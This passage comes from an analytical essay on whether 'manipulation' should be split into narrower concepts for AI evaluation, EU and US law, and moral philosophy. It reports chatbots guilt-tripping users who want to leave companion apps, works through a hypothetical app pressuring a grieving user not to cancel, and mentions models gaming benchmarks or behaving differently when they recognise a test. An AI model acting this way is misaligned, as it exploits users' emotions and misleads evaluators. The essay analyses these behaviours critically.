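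Harmful generation may be easier to label because a rater can look for dangerous content without deciding what the user ought to feel. This suggests that agreement between raters depends more on whether a label requires an evaluative judgment than on how narrow it is. If so, raters should find it easy to apply a rule such as the one against an AI claiming to need the user.

Neither team asked raters simply whether a reply was manipulative, so we can't tell from their results whether dividing the concept improves agreement. Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by randomly splitting raters into two groups and giving both the same conversations. They would ask one group whether the chatbot was manipulative and the other about each of the five successor notions. If the second group agreed more about deception, but less about autonomy, than the first group did about manipulation,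 evaluators would know which labels were worth adopting.

### Labels for users

Labels might also help people talking to a chatbot. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) define AI manipulation broadly, as covertly steering someone towards a hidden objective, but use narrower labels to explain it. Their interface, DISARM, shows users which manipulative tactics a chatbot is using and what hidden incentive they may serve. The prototype recognised 17 tactics, such as flattery and appeals to authority, and grouped them into emotional, cognitive and social pressure.

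In the main experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw the disclosures moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those who didn't. They also considered the advice more biased and the chatbot less ethical.

This is good evidence that telling people about manipulation can protect them, but it is less clear that the narrower labels were responsible. DISARM also warned people that the chatbot could be manipulative and told them what its goal might be, either of which might have been enough to protect them. A third group who received only a general warning would have helped separate these effects. Everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the results also don't show whether DISARM would make people distrust an honest one.

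Earlier interviews give some reason to think the labels helped. One of the 12 people who tried the prototype had "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how" until the labels made it clearer. But most people ignored a panel that listed every tactic and incentive in detail, and found the three broad groups easier to follow. So the right number of categories may depend on who is using them. A developer can study 17 tactics and their overlaps, while someone asking for advice may only want to know that the chatbot is using guilt to influence her.

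### Gaming the list

Once developers know the categories, they can train models to avoid them. Kran and colleagues recommend fine-tuning models against DarkBench, but this would be less of an improvement if the models switched to tactics that the benchmark doesn't cover than if they stopped manipulating people.

The companion apps show how easily that could happen. DarkBench defines user retention as trying to become the user's friend. That doesn't obviously cover a chatbot that says "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which was the most effective farewell in the companion-app experiment. Kran and colleagues also left out confirmshaming, which means making users feel ashamed to decline something, partly because they thought chatbots rarely used that sort of emotional manipulation. Later that year, the companion-app study found guilt and pleading in many of the farewells it collected.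 The omission was reasonable at the time, but it shows how quickly a list can go out of date.

Developers can game an umbrella score as well, by training a model until the judge stops objecting. Publishing the list of categories makes this easier because developers then know what the judge is looking for. Evaluators could keep some categories secret, or have people read a sample of conversations without a list and describe anything that bothers them. Neither method would work well if the model behaved differently whenever it recognised a test. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, writes that Google's new model is much more aware of being tested, though it is unclear how much this affects its results.

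### Manipulation spread over a conversation

Even an honest developer with a good list could miss manipulation that is spread over several replies. El-Sayed and colleagues warned in 2024 that long interactions let a system influence people in small steps they may not notice. DarkBench can't detect this because its judges see only one prompt and one reply. Akbulut and colleagues used longer conversations but still checked for tactics reply by reply. A chatbot that did to its user what Daphne did to Gabby, with a good reason for every step, could score zero on all eight tactics.

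Smith and colleagues partly deal with this by tracking tactics and hidden incentives across the conversation. Daphne has something close to a hidden incentive, so their broad definition of manipulation covers her even though she uses none of the usual tactics. However, they gave their chatbot its hidden objective, so they already knew it existed. A developer testing an ordinary product would first have to find out whether it had one.

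The test that separated Daphne from Leo can be applied without a list of tactics, because it depends only on whether people would have chosen differently if the influencer had wanted something else. The investment studies come close to applying it, since Gemini promoted different funds to different people. When the researchers told Gemini its goal but not which tactics to use, 62% of participants who had initially preferred the other fund switched to the one it was promoting, compared with 35% of those who read cards promoting a fund. But a chatbot that was just good at explaining investments could get the same result, so someone would still have to read the conversations to decide what, if anything, was wrong with them.

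## What the law would gain and lose

A company that tests its own chatbots can change its categories whenever it finds better ones, but a regulator has to apply the words legislators chose, and companies need to know in advance what those words forbid. Several European laws use "manipulate" or "manipulative" and the main American consumer statute uses neither, so we can compare the two approaches.

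### The elements of Article 5

The EU's AI Act prohibits a few uses of AI outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Manipulation comes first on the list. Under paragraph 1(a) of *Article 5*, nobody may market, supply or use an AI system if four conditions hold:

- Technique: the system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
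- Objective or effect: the aim or the result is to distort people's behaviour materially.
- Distortion: this happens by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not have decided otherwise.
- Harm: someone suffers significant harm as a result, or is reasonably likely to.

Paragraph 1(b) applies when a system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't mention techniques or informed decisions, but it keeps the conditions about distorted behaviour and significant harm.

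Most of the five successor notions have a counterpart here. Deception appears by name. Impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision is close to an autonomy violation, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats protecting autonomous decisions as the underlying goal of both paragraphs. Significant harm resembles harmful steering. Paragraph 1(b) covers some exploitation of biases and emotions, but only when the target belongs to a protected group.

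Article 5, by contrast, requires several of these things together. Leo's honest advice about the bakery cost Priya her savings, which made it harmful steering, but an AI system that gave the same advice wouldn't violate Article 5, because it would use none of the listed techniques. A chatbot that told a harmless lie wouldn't violate it either. So a legislator who replaced the word "manipulative" would change one of three techniques in one of four conditions, and the other conditions would still exclude most everyday manipulation.

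### How the guidelines separate manipulation from deception

The Act doesn't define "purposefully manipulative". The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 describe manipulative techniques as those designed, or objectively aiming, to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or psychological vulnerabilities. They describe deceptive techniques as those that present false or misleading information. According to the law firm Wiggin, the guidelines' examples include chatbots that impersonate other people, which is plainly deception. A chatbot that played on someone's loneliness while telling the truth wouldn't be deceptive, so it would be covered only if it counted as manipulative.

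The guidelines therefore already split the concept to some extent. They name deception separately, so "manipulative" mostly means bias exploitation and emotional exploitation that undermine autonomy.

The word "purposefully" raises the same problem as the Instagram algorithm that nobody meant to be manipulative. The guidelines accept that a system can pick up manipulative techniques in training without anyone designing them, but they are less strict about incidental effects when the provider has taken suitable precautions. This seems a sensible compromise, though a court could reject it. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, points out that the guidelines are not binding and that Article 5 has to be applied case by case.

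Courts have had little time to develop case law, because the prohibitions have applied only since 2 February 2025 and the rules for enforcing them only since 2 August 2026. For its first review of the list of prohibited practices, published as *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission examined 3,791 reported AI incidents and consulted governments, companies and the public. Most governments thought it was too early to change anything. The Commission concluded that AI companions may violate Article 5 if they exert manipulative or deceptive influence, or exploit vulnerabilities in a harmful way. That is true, but it wouldn't help the maker of a companion app work out whether the message "Please don't leave, I need you!" is legal.

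### A prohibition that didn't rely on manipulation

The same review considered AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. These systems do serious harm, and some people had hoped that Article 5 already covered them. The European Commission concluded that it did not, because the systems do not manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) adds a specific prohibition instead of stretching the concept of manipulation to cover such images. The prohibition applies from 2 December 2026 and also covers child sexual abuse material. It forbids companies to supply systems intended to make these images. It also forbids supplying systems that foreseeably and reproducibly make them, if the company hasn't taken reasonable safety measures. For images of adults, the accompanying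 explanation lists the relevant body parts, excludes cartoonish depictions, and allows images to which the person has explicitly consented.

A developer can learn much more from this than from the phrase "purposefully manipulative". But its scope takes several hundred words to explain, even though it covers a kind of image that most people would recognise immediately. A list of the ways one person can exploit another's guilt would probably be longer.

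The new prohibition also uses "manipulate" to mean editing an image. The explanation has to specify that changing the background of an existing intimate picture doesn't count. Article 5 now uses related words for influencing people and for altering pictures, which is a small reason to choose a different word for one of them.

### The proposal to define the Act's terms

Franklin and colleagues wanted legislators to settle more of this in advance. They were responding to a June 2023 draft of Article 5, which contained most of the present wording. They proposed identifying manipulative techniques by three of the features that Carroll and colleagues had described: incentives, intent and covertness.

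A legal definition of manipulation that requires covertness would exclude too much. Franklin and colleagues point out that people can recognise a guilt trip while it is happening and still be manipulated by it. They recommend covertness as a good but imperfect proxy. This may be acceptable in research, where someone can re-examine the exceptions. But under a statute with this requirement, a company accused of guilt-tripping its users could defend itself by proving that they had noticed.

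The proposed definition of "subliminal" is very broad. It covers influence whose target is likely to be unaware of the attempt, how it works, or its effect on her decisions. Much ordinary advertising would qualify, so the proposal adds a check on whether the technique significantly reduces people's capacity to act on their values. Most covert manipulation would still count as subliminal. Each term would be clearer than it is now, but a regulator would still have trouble telling them apart.

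Their definition of an informed decision has a further problem. It requires full comprehension, accurate and sufficient information, awareness of the AI's influence, and the absence of subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. But Article 5 treats using such a technique and impairing an informed decision as separate conditions. If a decision can't be informed when a manipulative technique is present, proving the first condition nearly proves the second. That would make cases easier to win, but it would also remove most of a safeguard for companies through a definition.

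Franklin and colleagues' best suggestion is probably to add preferences to the Act, which refers only to behaviour. A recommender could change what someone wants this year and affect what she does much later, when nobody would connect the two. Legislators didn't adopt this suggestion. The draft also protected people from exploitation of their "personality traits", a vague term that Franklin and colleagues wanted to replace with a wider notion of psychological traits. Legislators chose the simpler solution of leaving personality out of the final version.

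### Two broader European rules

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair users' ability to make free and informed decisions. Unlike Article 5 of the AI Act, it doesn't require significant harm. Its last clause is a catch-all, so a regulator who can't prove manipulation may still be able to prove impairment.

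The Digital Services Act's ban on manipulative design exempts small companies and does not apply where consumer or data protection law already covers the practice. In a policy brief, the DSA Observatory (2026) argues that the Act's scope and enforcement are insufficient to prevent harmful design, and calls for new consumer legislation.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses the umbrella term "manipulation" differently. Developers of the most advanced models can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The large-scale risks they must assess include cyberattacks and "harmful manipulation". The latter covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, when it is aimed at large populations or people making high-stakes decisions.

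Since persuasion is included, a model that changed many people's minds with good arguments might have to be assessed too. Broad terms are easier to defend in rules about what to investigate than in rules about what to punish, because examining a harmless model wastes some effort, whereas a fine for honest persuasion would punish someone who had done nothing wrong.

### Six ways to violate a consumer's autonomy

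Brenncke (2023), in *Regulating Dark Patterns*, divides the matter up more systematically. He examined European rules on dark patterns and asked what each protects. His answer is a consumer's ability to decide on the basis of the information that the law requires companies to provide, correctly understood. He then sorted violations of this ability into six categories:

1. Undermining required information, for example by burying a fee in a long document.
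2. Deception, which causes a false belief on which the consumer bases her decision.
3. Getting consumers to make an agreement without reflection. A green button that usually leads to the next level of a game might suddenly buy something instead.
4. Negative friction, which imposes unreasonable costs in time, effort or emotion on someone who wants to make a decision or stick to it.
5. Presenting options in a non-neutral way, such as a bright "Agree to all" button beside a faint "Reject all".
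6. Manipulation.

The hotel that reveals its compulsory fees at the last step could fall into the first, second or fourth category, depending on whether a guest overlooks the full price, starts booking because she believes the advertised one, or pays to avoid wasting the time she has spent. Brenncke thinks the later correction doesn't undo the deception, because the guest has already decided to spend time on the booking. (AgentDecept, the test of AI agents, takes the opposite view of later corrections.)

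Brenncke's categories have an advantage here over the notion of bias exploitation. Psychologists disagree about which bias explains why late fees work. A regulator who had to prove that the hotel exploited a particular bias would have to take a side in that dispute, but with Brenncke's categories, the regulator could look at what happened to the guest's decision.

He also counts an asymmetry as a wrong only if it places an unreasonable burden on people and actually deters them. If a customer can subscribe with one click but needs two to cancel, the company hasn't violated her autonomy, because a second click doesn't deter anyone.

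### Why the sixth category might be redundant

Brenncke includes manipulation because Article 25 mentions it, but he thinks the category isn't needed to establish a violation. Following Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, he takes manipulation to mean covertly and intentionally exploiting people's weaknesses. To find out whether this violates autonomy, we have to look at the first five categories.

He still sees a use for the word "manipulation". A violation of autonomy isn't automatically serious enough for the state to forbid, but the case for intervening is stronger if the company also acted intentionally, hid what it was doing and profited from it. "Manipulation" then works rather like premeditation in criminal law, which makes a killing worse but doesn't help to establish that one occurred.

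This is the closest any lawyer in this debate comes to replacing the concept, and it gives the narrower notions real support. But the concept is redundant partly because he requires manipulation to involve one of the first five violations, so no case of it can fall outside them. A gym's app might do to its customers what Daphne did to Gabby, suggesting one sensible upgrade after another until they had bought the most expensive membership. Each offer would be accurate, easy to refuse and neutrally presented. None of the first five categories would fit very well, and someone who calls the app manipulative would see this as a gap in the list.

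Brenncke could fairly reply that he derived his categories from existing law on interface design and limited them to practices that exploit biases. They are meant to help officials interpret that law, not to cover everything people mean by "manipulation". His reading also has the odd result that a narrower category protects people from open guilt trips better than the umbrella term does. Open guilt trips don't count as manipulation, because they aren't covert, but they can count as negative friction, because he includes emotional burdens.

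### American law

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, whether or not the company intended to. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test mentions manipulation or autonomy.

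The two approaches can cover the same conduct. Amazon used to make customers go through several pages of warnings and confusing buttons to cancel Prime. Brenncke recounts that Amazon simplified the procedure in the EU in 2022 after talks with the European Commission. The Federal Trade Commission sued in 2023, relying partly on a statute that requires companies to offer a simple way to stop recurring charges, and Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay $2.5 billion. Neither result depended on whether the cancellation pages were manipulative.

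California's privacy law defines a dark pattern as an interface "designed or manipulated" with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing a user's autonomy, decisions or choice. "Manipulated" here describes the interface, not the user, and the test is essentially whether the interface violates the user's autonomy. Members of Congress introduced a similar bill, the DETOUR Act, in 2019 and again in 2023.

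Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, has a section called "Manipulation of Human Behavior". It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to incite or encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. This is a kind of harmful steering, so a system that used honest arguments to urge someone to commit a crime would violate the rule, while one that cheated her out of her savings might not. The rule is fairly clear, but its heading gives a poor idea of what it covers.

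### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the main EU directive on unfair commercial practices, in force since 2005. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) counts nearly twenty new and fairly specific obligations in the proposal. The European Parliament and the member states still have to take positions, so the text may change.

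The proposal adds narrow rules and keeps the broad ones. According to Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act*, it keeps the general prohibition on unfair practices and the existing rules on misleading and aggressive ones. It would also extend the list of practices that are always illegal. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Publishes Long-awaited Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives as examples false claims that a product is running out, pre-ticked boxes, and shaming consumers for choices that don't benefit the business.

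A specific rule can be too broad as well as too narrow. One of the law firm's examples of shaming is "We're sad to see you go", which is much milder than the messages the companion apps sent to people who were leaving. If it counts as shaming, the apps' pleas presumably would too, but so might a shop's polite remark that it is sorry to lose a customer.

In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the Act's ideas but think parts of its text need clarifying. They also ask whether the Act would protect consumers well enough when AI agents are involved.

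### A truthful chatbot that makes it hard to leave

Suppose Nora pays $15 a month for a companion app and tells the chatbot that she is cancelling. It answers that the company will delete its record of their conversations, including everything she said while her father was dying. It adds that, by her own account, nobody else has listened to her this year. All of this is true. She tries twice more, gets similar answers, and ends up paying for another year. The company told the chatbot to respond this way after a test showed that such answers reduced cancellations.

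People might call this emotional coercion, but it isn't coercion as Sunstein uses the word, which involves force or something like an employer's threat of dismissal. Most would also call it manipulative. Here is how it would probably fare if each rule applied where Nora lives:

| Rule | Main difficulty | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act, deception | The chatbot said nothing false | Probably legal |
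| Federal Trade Commission Act, unfairness | Nora could have insisted on cancelling | Uncertain |
| Texas AI law | The aim was not self-harm, violence or crime | Legal |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | $180 is hardly significant harm | Probably legal |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Loneliness is not a listed vulnerability | Probably legal |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | A private chat is probably not an online platform | Probably doesn't apply |
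| Code of practice for general-purpose AI | It concerns large-scale risks | Doesn't apply to one exchange |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act | The chatbot may not have shamed her | Uncertain |

The deception claim would be stronger if Nora could have downloaded the conversations and the chatbot hadn't mentioned it, since leaving out an important fact can mislead people. To show unfairness, the Federal Trade Commission could add up the money that many customers lost. Nora's distress would be harder to use, because the Commission's 1980 policy statement said that emotional harm doesn't ordinarily make a practice unfair. The statute about recurring charges might serve her better than either test. If she had to get past the chatbot to cancel, a regulator could ask whether that was a simple way to stop paying, without needing to discuss her feelings.

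Article 5(1)(a) comes closer to describing what happened. The company used the technique on purpose, and its own test is evidence of the effect. Nora knew what the chatbot was doing, but the Act's explanatory text covers techniques that people notice and still can't resist. Her decision is harder to call uninformed, since she had all the relevant facts. A regulator would have to argue that grief impaired her ability to use them. Even then, the case would fail because there was no significant harm.

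If Article 25 of the Digital Services Act did apply, Brenncke's fourth category would fit Nora well. She had made a decision, and the company put an emotional burden on her for sticking to it. The remaining question would be whether that burden was unreasonable. The company could reasonably have told her once that it would delete the conversations, since she might have wanted to know. It is much harder to justify the remark that nobody else listens to her, or the repetition.

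A company can get around a specific prohibition, such as the proposed rule against shaming. The chatbot made Nora feel sad and afraid of losing something, but perhaps not ashamed. A regulator might still succeed under the general rule on unfair or aggressive practices, which is a good reason to keep that rule.

The word "manipulative" doesn't change any of these results, because in Article 5, where it matters most, the case fails for lack of significant harm. If Nora had spent her life savings on the app in the same way, the harm would be significant, and the result could depend on the technique. The chatbot's replies were neither subliminal nor deceptive, so if legislators had deleted "manipulative" without replacing it, Article 5(1)(a) wouldn't protect her. The phrase "exploits an emotion that the person is poorly placed to resist" would cover her case about as well as "manipulative" does.

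### What narrower terms would change

Narrower terms would give companies clearer notice of what is illegal if they describe things a designer can check, such as how many screens a customer must pass through to cancel or whether a claim about low stock is true. Violations would also be easier to prove, because a regulator could use the app and inspect the company's stock records. The term "emotional exploitation" wouldn't have the same advantages, because a court would have to decide how much sadness is appropriate when someone loses a year of conversations with a chatbot.

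It is less clear whether narrower terms would make the law more consistent. Lewis Silkin and the Society for Computers & Law both report that countries have interpreted the 2005 directive differently, which is one reason for replacing it. But the proposed remedy is mainly a single regulation that applies directly in every country, and legislators could write one in either broad or narrow terms. Even under a narrow term such as "shaming", two national authorities could disagree about whether the message "We're sad to see you go" qualifies.

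If legislators removed the word "manipulation" from a provision, the size of the resulting loophole would depend on the remaining wording. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act would lose little, because it also covers anything else that materially impairs free and informed decisions. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has no such catch-all in its list of techniques, so it would no longer cover truthful pressure unless a new term did. Anyone proposing to remove the word from the law would therefore have to examine each statute separately.

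Legislators also can't revise a list as quickly as companies can invent practices that aren't on it. The European Commission can add some uses of AI to the Act's list of high-risk systems on its own, but changing Article 5 requires new legislation. The prohibition on intimate images passed fairly quickly, in a package that the Commission proposed in November 2025 and that became law the following July, but the problem was urgent and few people wanted to defend the images. The directive on unfair practices was more than twenty years old when the Commission proposed to replace it, and for much of that time regulators had to handle dark patterns under its general terms.

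Changing settled language would cause other problems. Courts tend to assume that legislators who change a word mean to change the law. If "manipulative" were replaced with "exploits a bias or an emotion", companies would argue that anything covered only by the old word was now legal. They would also have to revise policies and contracts written for the old wording, and existing guidelines on that wording would be out of date.

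Legislators can avoid most of this expense by leaving the word "manipulation" in the statute and putting the narrower notions in guidelines. Brenncke recommends something similar for Article 25, with his categories forming a layer between the general prohibition and the list of specific practices. Officials could then add a category when companies found a new trick. But guidelines don't bind the courts, so a company that had avoided every practice on the list could still lose its case.

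## The moral force of the word, and what happened to other contested terms

Legislators who keep the word "manipulation" in a statute also keep the disapproval it expresses. Nora, who paid for another year of her companion app because the chatbot made canceling so painful, could tell a friend that the app had exploited an emotion that was hard for her to resist. That would be accurate, but "it manipulated me" is a stronger complaint. How much people would lose by giving it up depends partly on why it is stronger.

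### Is "manipulation" a thick concept?

A thick concept describes and evaluates at once. If you call a man cruel, you describe him as hurting others without minding, and you also criticise him. Thin concepts, such as wrong or bad, evaluate but describe very little.

On one view, manipulation is a thick concept, so nobody fully understands it without seeing that it is bad. This view still allows that manipulation is sometimes justified. On a reading that Jongepier and Klenk take from the philosopher Marcia Baron, manipulation is a pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is always a reason against it but other considerations can outweigh that reason.

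Allen Wood's heckler example is awkward for the view that manipulation is a thick concept. A politician at a rally could ask security guards to remove a heckler, but instead she silences him by skilful manipulation. We might well applaud her. A defender of the view can reply that she wronged the heckler slightly while sparing him something worse, though it is hard to see what he could complain about.

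Wood's main argument is that calling something manipulative would explain less about what is wrong with it if badness were part of the word's meaning. Suppose someone asks what is wrong with social media, and a friend answers that it can be manipulative. This seems informative, but if "manipulative" partly meant being a bad kind of influence, the friend would be saying, in part, that social media is bad because it influences people badly.

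The argument works well against anyone who defines manipulation as wrongful influence. If "murder" means wrongful killing, calling a killing murder doesn't explain much about why it was wrong. But the argument is weaker against the claim that manipulation is a thick concept. If you ask what was wrong with how a man treated his dog, and I say that he was cruel, I have told you something, because he might have been merely careless. That information comes from the descriptive part of the concept of cruelty. Jongepier and Klenk allow that "manipulative" would still be informative in this way. However, philosophers have been unable to agree on what the descriptive part of "manipulative" is, so the friend would explain more by saying that social media keeps people scrolling by making them anxious.

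In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, Gibert (2023) argues that we can't identify what makes manipulation wrong without mentioning some other wrong, though she says most philosophers think we can. If she is right, calling an act manipulative at best begins to explain why it was wrong, and we have to ask what else the manipulator did wrong, such as betraying someone's trust.

Sunstein rejects the thick reading and prefers to define manipulation first and judge it later. He thinks a manipulative act can be good, for example when someone manipulates a spouse into avoiding a serious health risk. But he admits that his preferred definitions include something like an account of why manipulation is presumptively wrong. These positions are consistent. A chemist can define a poison by its effects on the body without calling it bad, even though those effects are the reason not to drink it. The successor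 notions could work the same way, with a definition that identifies the conduct and a separate argument about whether it was wrong.

Jongepier and Klenk suggest a compromise, which is to grant that manipulation isn't always bad but say that it usually is. For practical purposes, that may be enough. If most of what people call manipulation is bad, listeners will assume the next case is too, whether or not badness is part of the word's meaning. The successor notions wouldn't sound neutral either. "Deception" and "violation" are already criticisms, and "exploitation" nearly is. In *Exploitation*, Wood (1995) denies that exploitation is wrong by definition, but thinks that people find it shameful to take advantage of someone's vulnerability and degrading to be the victim.

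### Immediate condemnation and careless accusation

The philosopher David Braddon-Mitchell's theory of reactive concepts would explain why a good definition might not replace the old word (in *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics*, edited by Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett, 2020). On the usual picture, recognising something leads us to act only when combined with a desire. Someone who believes there is a possum nearby will run away if she wants to avoid possums and go closer if she wants to cuddle one. But if she has a reactive concept of possums, recognising one directly makes her flee. His more serious examples are racist concepts, which produce fear and dislike in this way, and he thinks some thick moral concepts may work similarly.

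If manipulation is a reactive concept, someone who thinks "he's manipulating me" will pull back at once. This could protect her, because a person under pressure may not have time to work out exactly what is wrong. We couldn't give her the same protection by teaching her the five successor notions. As Braddon-Mitchell points out, we can understand a racist concept perfectly well without acquiring the reaction that goes with it. Similarly, a user could learn what bias exploitation is and feel no urge to close the app.

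Braddon-Mitchell says it is an empirical question whether people have reactive concepts at all. To test this for manipulation, researchers could randomly assign users to be warned either that a chatbot "is manipulating you" or that it "is exploiting a bias in your judgment", then compare how many in each group leave. Any difference might arise only because the first warning is easier to understand, so the researchers would also have to check how well users understood each warning.

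But a quick reaction to the word "manipulation" is helpful only if the judgment behind it is sound. Suppose a doctor tells a heavy smoker that she may not live to see her daughter finish school. The warning is true and relevant, but the patient's brother calls it manipulative, and the patient stops listening. The doctor can't easily defend herself, because anything reassuring she says may look like more manipulation. If the brother accused her of deception instead, he would have to identify something false, and if he accused her of emotional exploitation, he would have to explain why the patient's fear was excessive.

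Narrower terms therefore slow accusers down, including those who are right. The delay is acceptable when a regulator is deciding whether to fine a company, but it may not be when someone is trying to warn a friend about a new boyfriend.

### Naming a pattern

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker discusses Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor's repeated unwanted advances. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had no name for what had happened. She said her reasons were personal, and officials refused her claim. The women who took up her case considered names such as "sexual coercion", but they wanted a term that covered a range of persistent behaviour, some of it subtle. They settled on "sexual harassment". Fricker calls it "hermeneutical injustice" when a gap in shared concepts leaves people unable to make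 sense of their own experience.

Retiring "manipulation" wouldn't leave such a large gap, since people would still have the narrower terms, but they might find it harder to describe conduct that continues for years. Suppose Elena's husband sulks when she sees her friends, praises her lavishly when she stays at home, and once invented an illness to stop her going away. She could report one deception and several instances of emotional exploitation, and a sceptical listener could excuse each one. When she says "he manipulates me", she is saying that the incidents form a pattern and that she expects more of them.

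An engineered term can describe a pattern too. England and Wales made "controlling or coercive behaviour" in intimate and family relationships a crime in 2015, and prosecutors must prove that the behaviour was repeated or continuous. If the effect on Elena is serious enough, her complaint may fit this offence. Covert sequencing, which would cover Daphne's hidden plan for Gabby, also describes a pattern. So this loss is partly a reason to include a term for patterns among the replacements.

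### Complaining together

People also use the word to voice a shared complaint. Sunstein recounts how Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week in 2012 to test whether emotions spread between them. Some users saw fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Those who saw fewer negative posts went on to write fewer negative posts themselves. The experiment caused widespread alarm because people saw that a platform could manipulate its users' feelings.

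With only the five successor notions, the critics would have had trouble agreeing on a complaint. The posts were real, so any sadness they caused may have been fitting. It was hard to identify a particular choice Facebook had interfered with, and the harm to most users was probably small. One critic might have objected to the lack of consent and another to the risk for depressed teenagers, but both could say that Facebook was manipulating people and sign the same petition. The company would then have had to answer them, even if their agreement didn't last because a consent form would satisfy only the first critic.

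### Dividing privacy

Philosophers and lawyers have also debated whether to divide other concepts, and privacy is probably the closest parallel. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1975 that the right to privacy is a cluster of rights that people have on other grounds. In one of her examples, a man keeps a pornographic picture in a wall safe, and someone uses an X-ray device to look at it through the wall. Thomson thinks this violates the man's rights over his property, and that other invasions of privacy violate people's rights over their own persons. On her view, we can explain why each invasion is wrong without mentioning privacy, and we needn't look for anything they all have in common.

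T. M. Scanlon replied that privacy rights do have something in common, because they all protect our interest in being free from certain kinds of intrusion. Someone could similarly accept that deception, guilt trips and hidden plans violate different rules, but hold that we have all those rules because we don't want other people to operate us like machines.

In 2006, the legal scholar Daniel Solove published a more detailed division, listing sixteen activities that can harm privacy, including surveillance, blackmail and breach of confidentiality. He kept "privacy" as an umbrella term and thought the activities resembled each other as members of a family do. Ryan Calo, another legal scholar, objected that this approach gives no rule for deciding whether a new harm belongs on the list. A list of manipulative tactics has the same weakness.

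American courts had divided privacy long before Solove did. In 1960 William Prosser sorted the cases into four wrongs: intruding on someone, publicising private facts, presenting someone in a false light, and using someone's name or likeness for gain. Many courts adopted his categories, so a claimant normally has to prove one of the four. The public and the courts still use the general term "invasion of privacy".

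### Abandoning "fake news"

Several writers wanted people to stop using the term "fake news" altogether. Habgood-Coote, in *Stop Talking about Fake News!*, argues that it has no stable meaning, that we already have words such as "lie" and "misleading", and that politicians use it as propaganda. People applied it to satirical television programmes, then to false stories that websites published for profit, and finally to bad information of any kind. Donald Trump used it for reports he didn't like. Habgood-Coote advises people to drop the term but doesn't want it banned.

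He calls "fake news" an epistemic slur, a term speakers use to insult a news source and tell others to distrust it. Coady (2019), in *The Trouble With 'Fake News'*, discusses governments and technology companies that have used the term to marginalise opinions that challenge their power. This is the danger of careless accusation on a much larger scale. A term that expresses strong disapproval and has an unclear meaning is convenient for silencing people, and "manipulation" has both features to some degree.

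In *Why we should keep talking about fake news* (2019), Jessica Pepp, Eliot Michaelson and Rachel Sterken reply that these reasons aren't sufficient to abandon the term. Many useful terms, such as "insider trading" and "spousal abuse", have disputed definitions. Elsewhere (2019), they define fake news as arising when people treat stories as the product of standard journalistic practice when they aren't. This definition doesn't require anyone to intend to deceive, so software can spread fake news. Pepp and her co-authors repaired the concept of manipulation in much the same way.

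In *"Fake News" and Conceptual Ethics*, Brown (2019) gives "manipulative" as an example of a contested term that we shouldn't abandon just because people disagree about it. He doesn't think misuse is a good enough reason either. People sometimes take "feminist" to mean someone who thinks women are superior, but feminists can explain what they mean and keep using the word.

In a later paper, *Fake News, Conceptual Engineering, and Linguistic Resistance*, Habgood-Coote answers that defects in meaning come in degrees. He argues that we should abandon a term when using it does more harm than good, and when getting people to stop wouldn't do more harm than good. He thinks "fake news" has no stable set of core cases, whereas we can agree that spousal abuse takes place between partners. Citing Fricker, he would also keep "sexual harassment", because we would lose important descriptive resources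 without it.

By these standards, "manipulation" is in much better condition than "fake news". Hardly anyone would deny that Iago manipulated Othello, and the narrower terms probably can't describe everything people use the word for. Its condition could worsen if people began to call every chatbot reply they disliked manipulative.

Some evidence suggests that an organisation can change the vocabulary of its own documents but has much less influence over everyone else's. In October 2018 the British government took steps to stop civil servants writing "fake news" in official documents and to adopt agreed definitions of "misinformation" and "disinformation", as Johnstone (2018) reported in *Government bans use of phrase 'fake news'*. But Krämer (2021), in *Stop studying "fake news"*, noted a growing research literature on fake news despite calls to avoid the term. The German word "Lügenpresse"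 ("lying press") has a worse history, since the Nazis used it to attack newspapers. Habgood-Coote recounts that the Association for the German Language named it the non-word of the year in 2014. Some journalists now refuse to use it, but German and Austrian newspapers still print it widely.

### Abandoning "democracy"

Herman Cappelen proposes in *The Concept of Democracy* (2023) that we consider giving up the words "democracy" and "democratic". He thinks people mean such different things by them that many disputes about what is democratic are merely verbal. The words also carry so much approval that a speaker can recommend an institution without describing it. It would be clearer to specify who can vote, on what, and whether a court can overrule the result.

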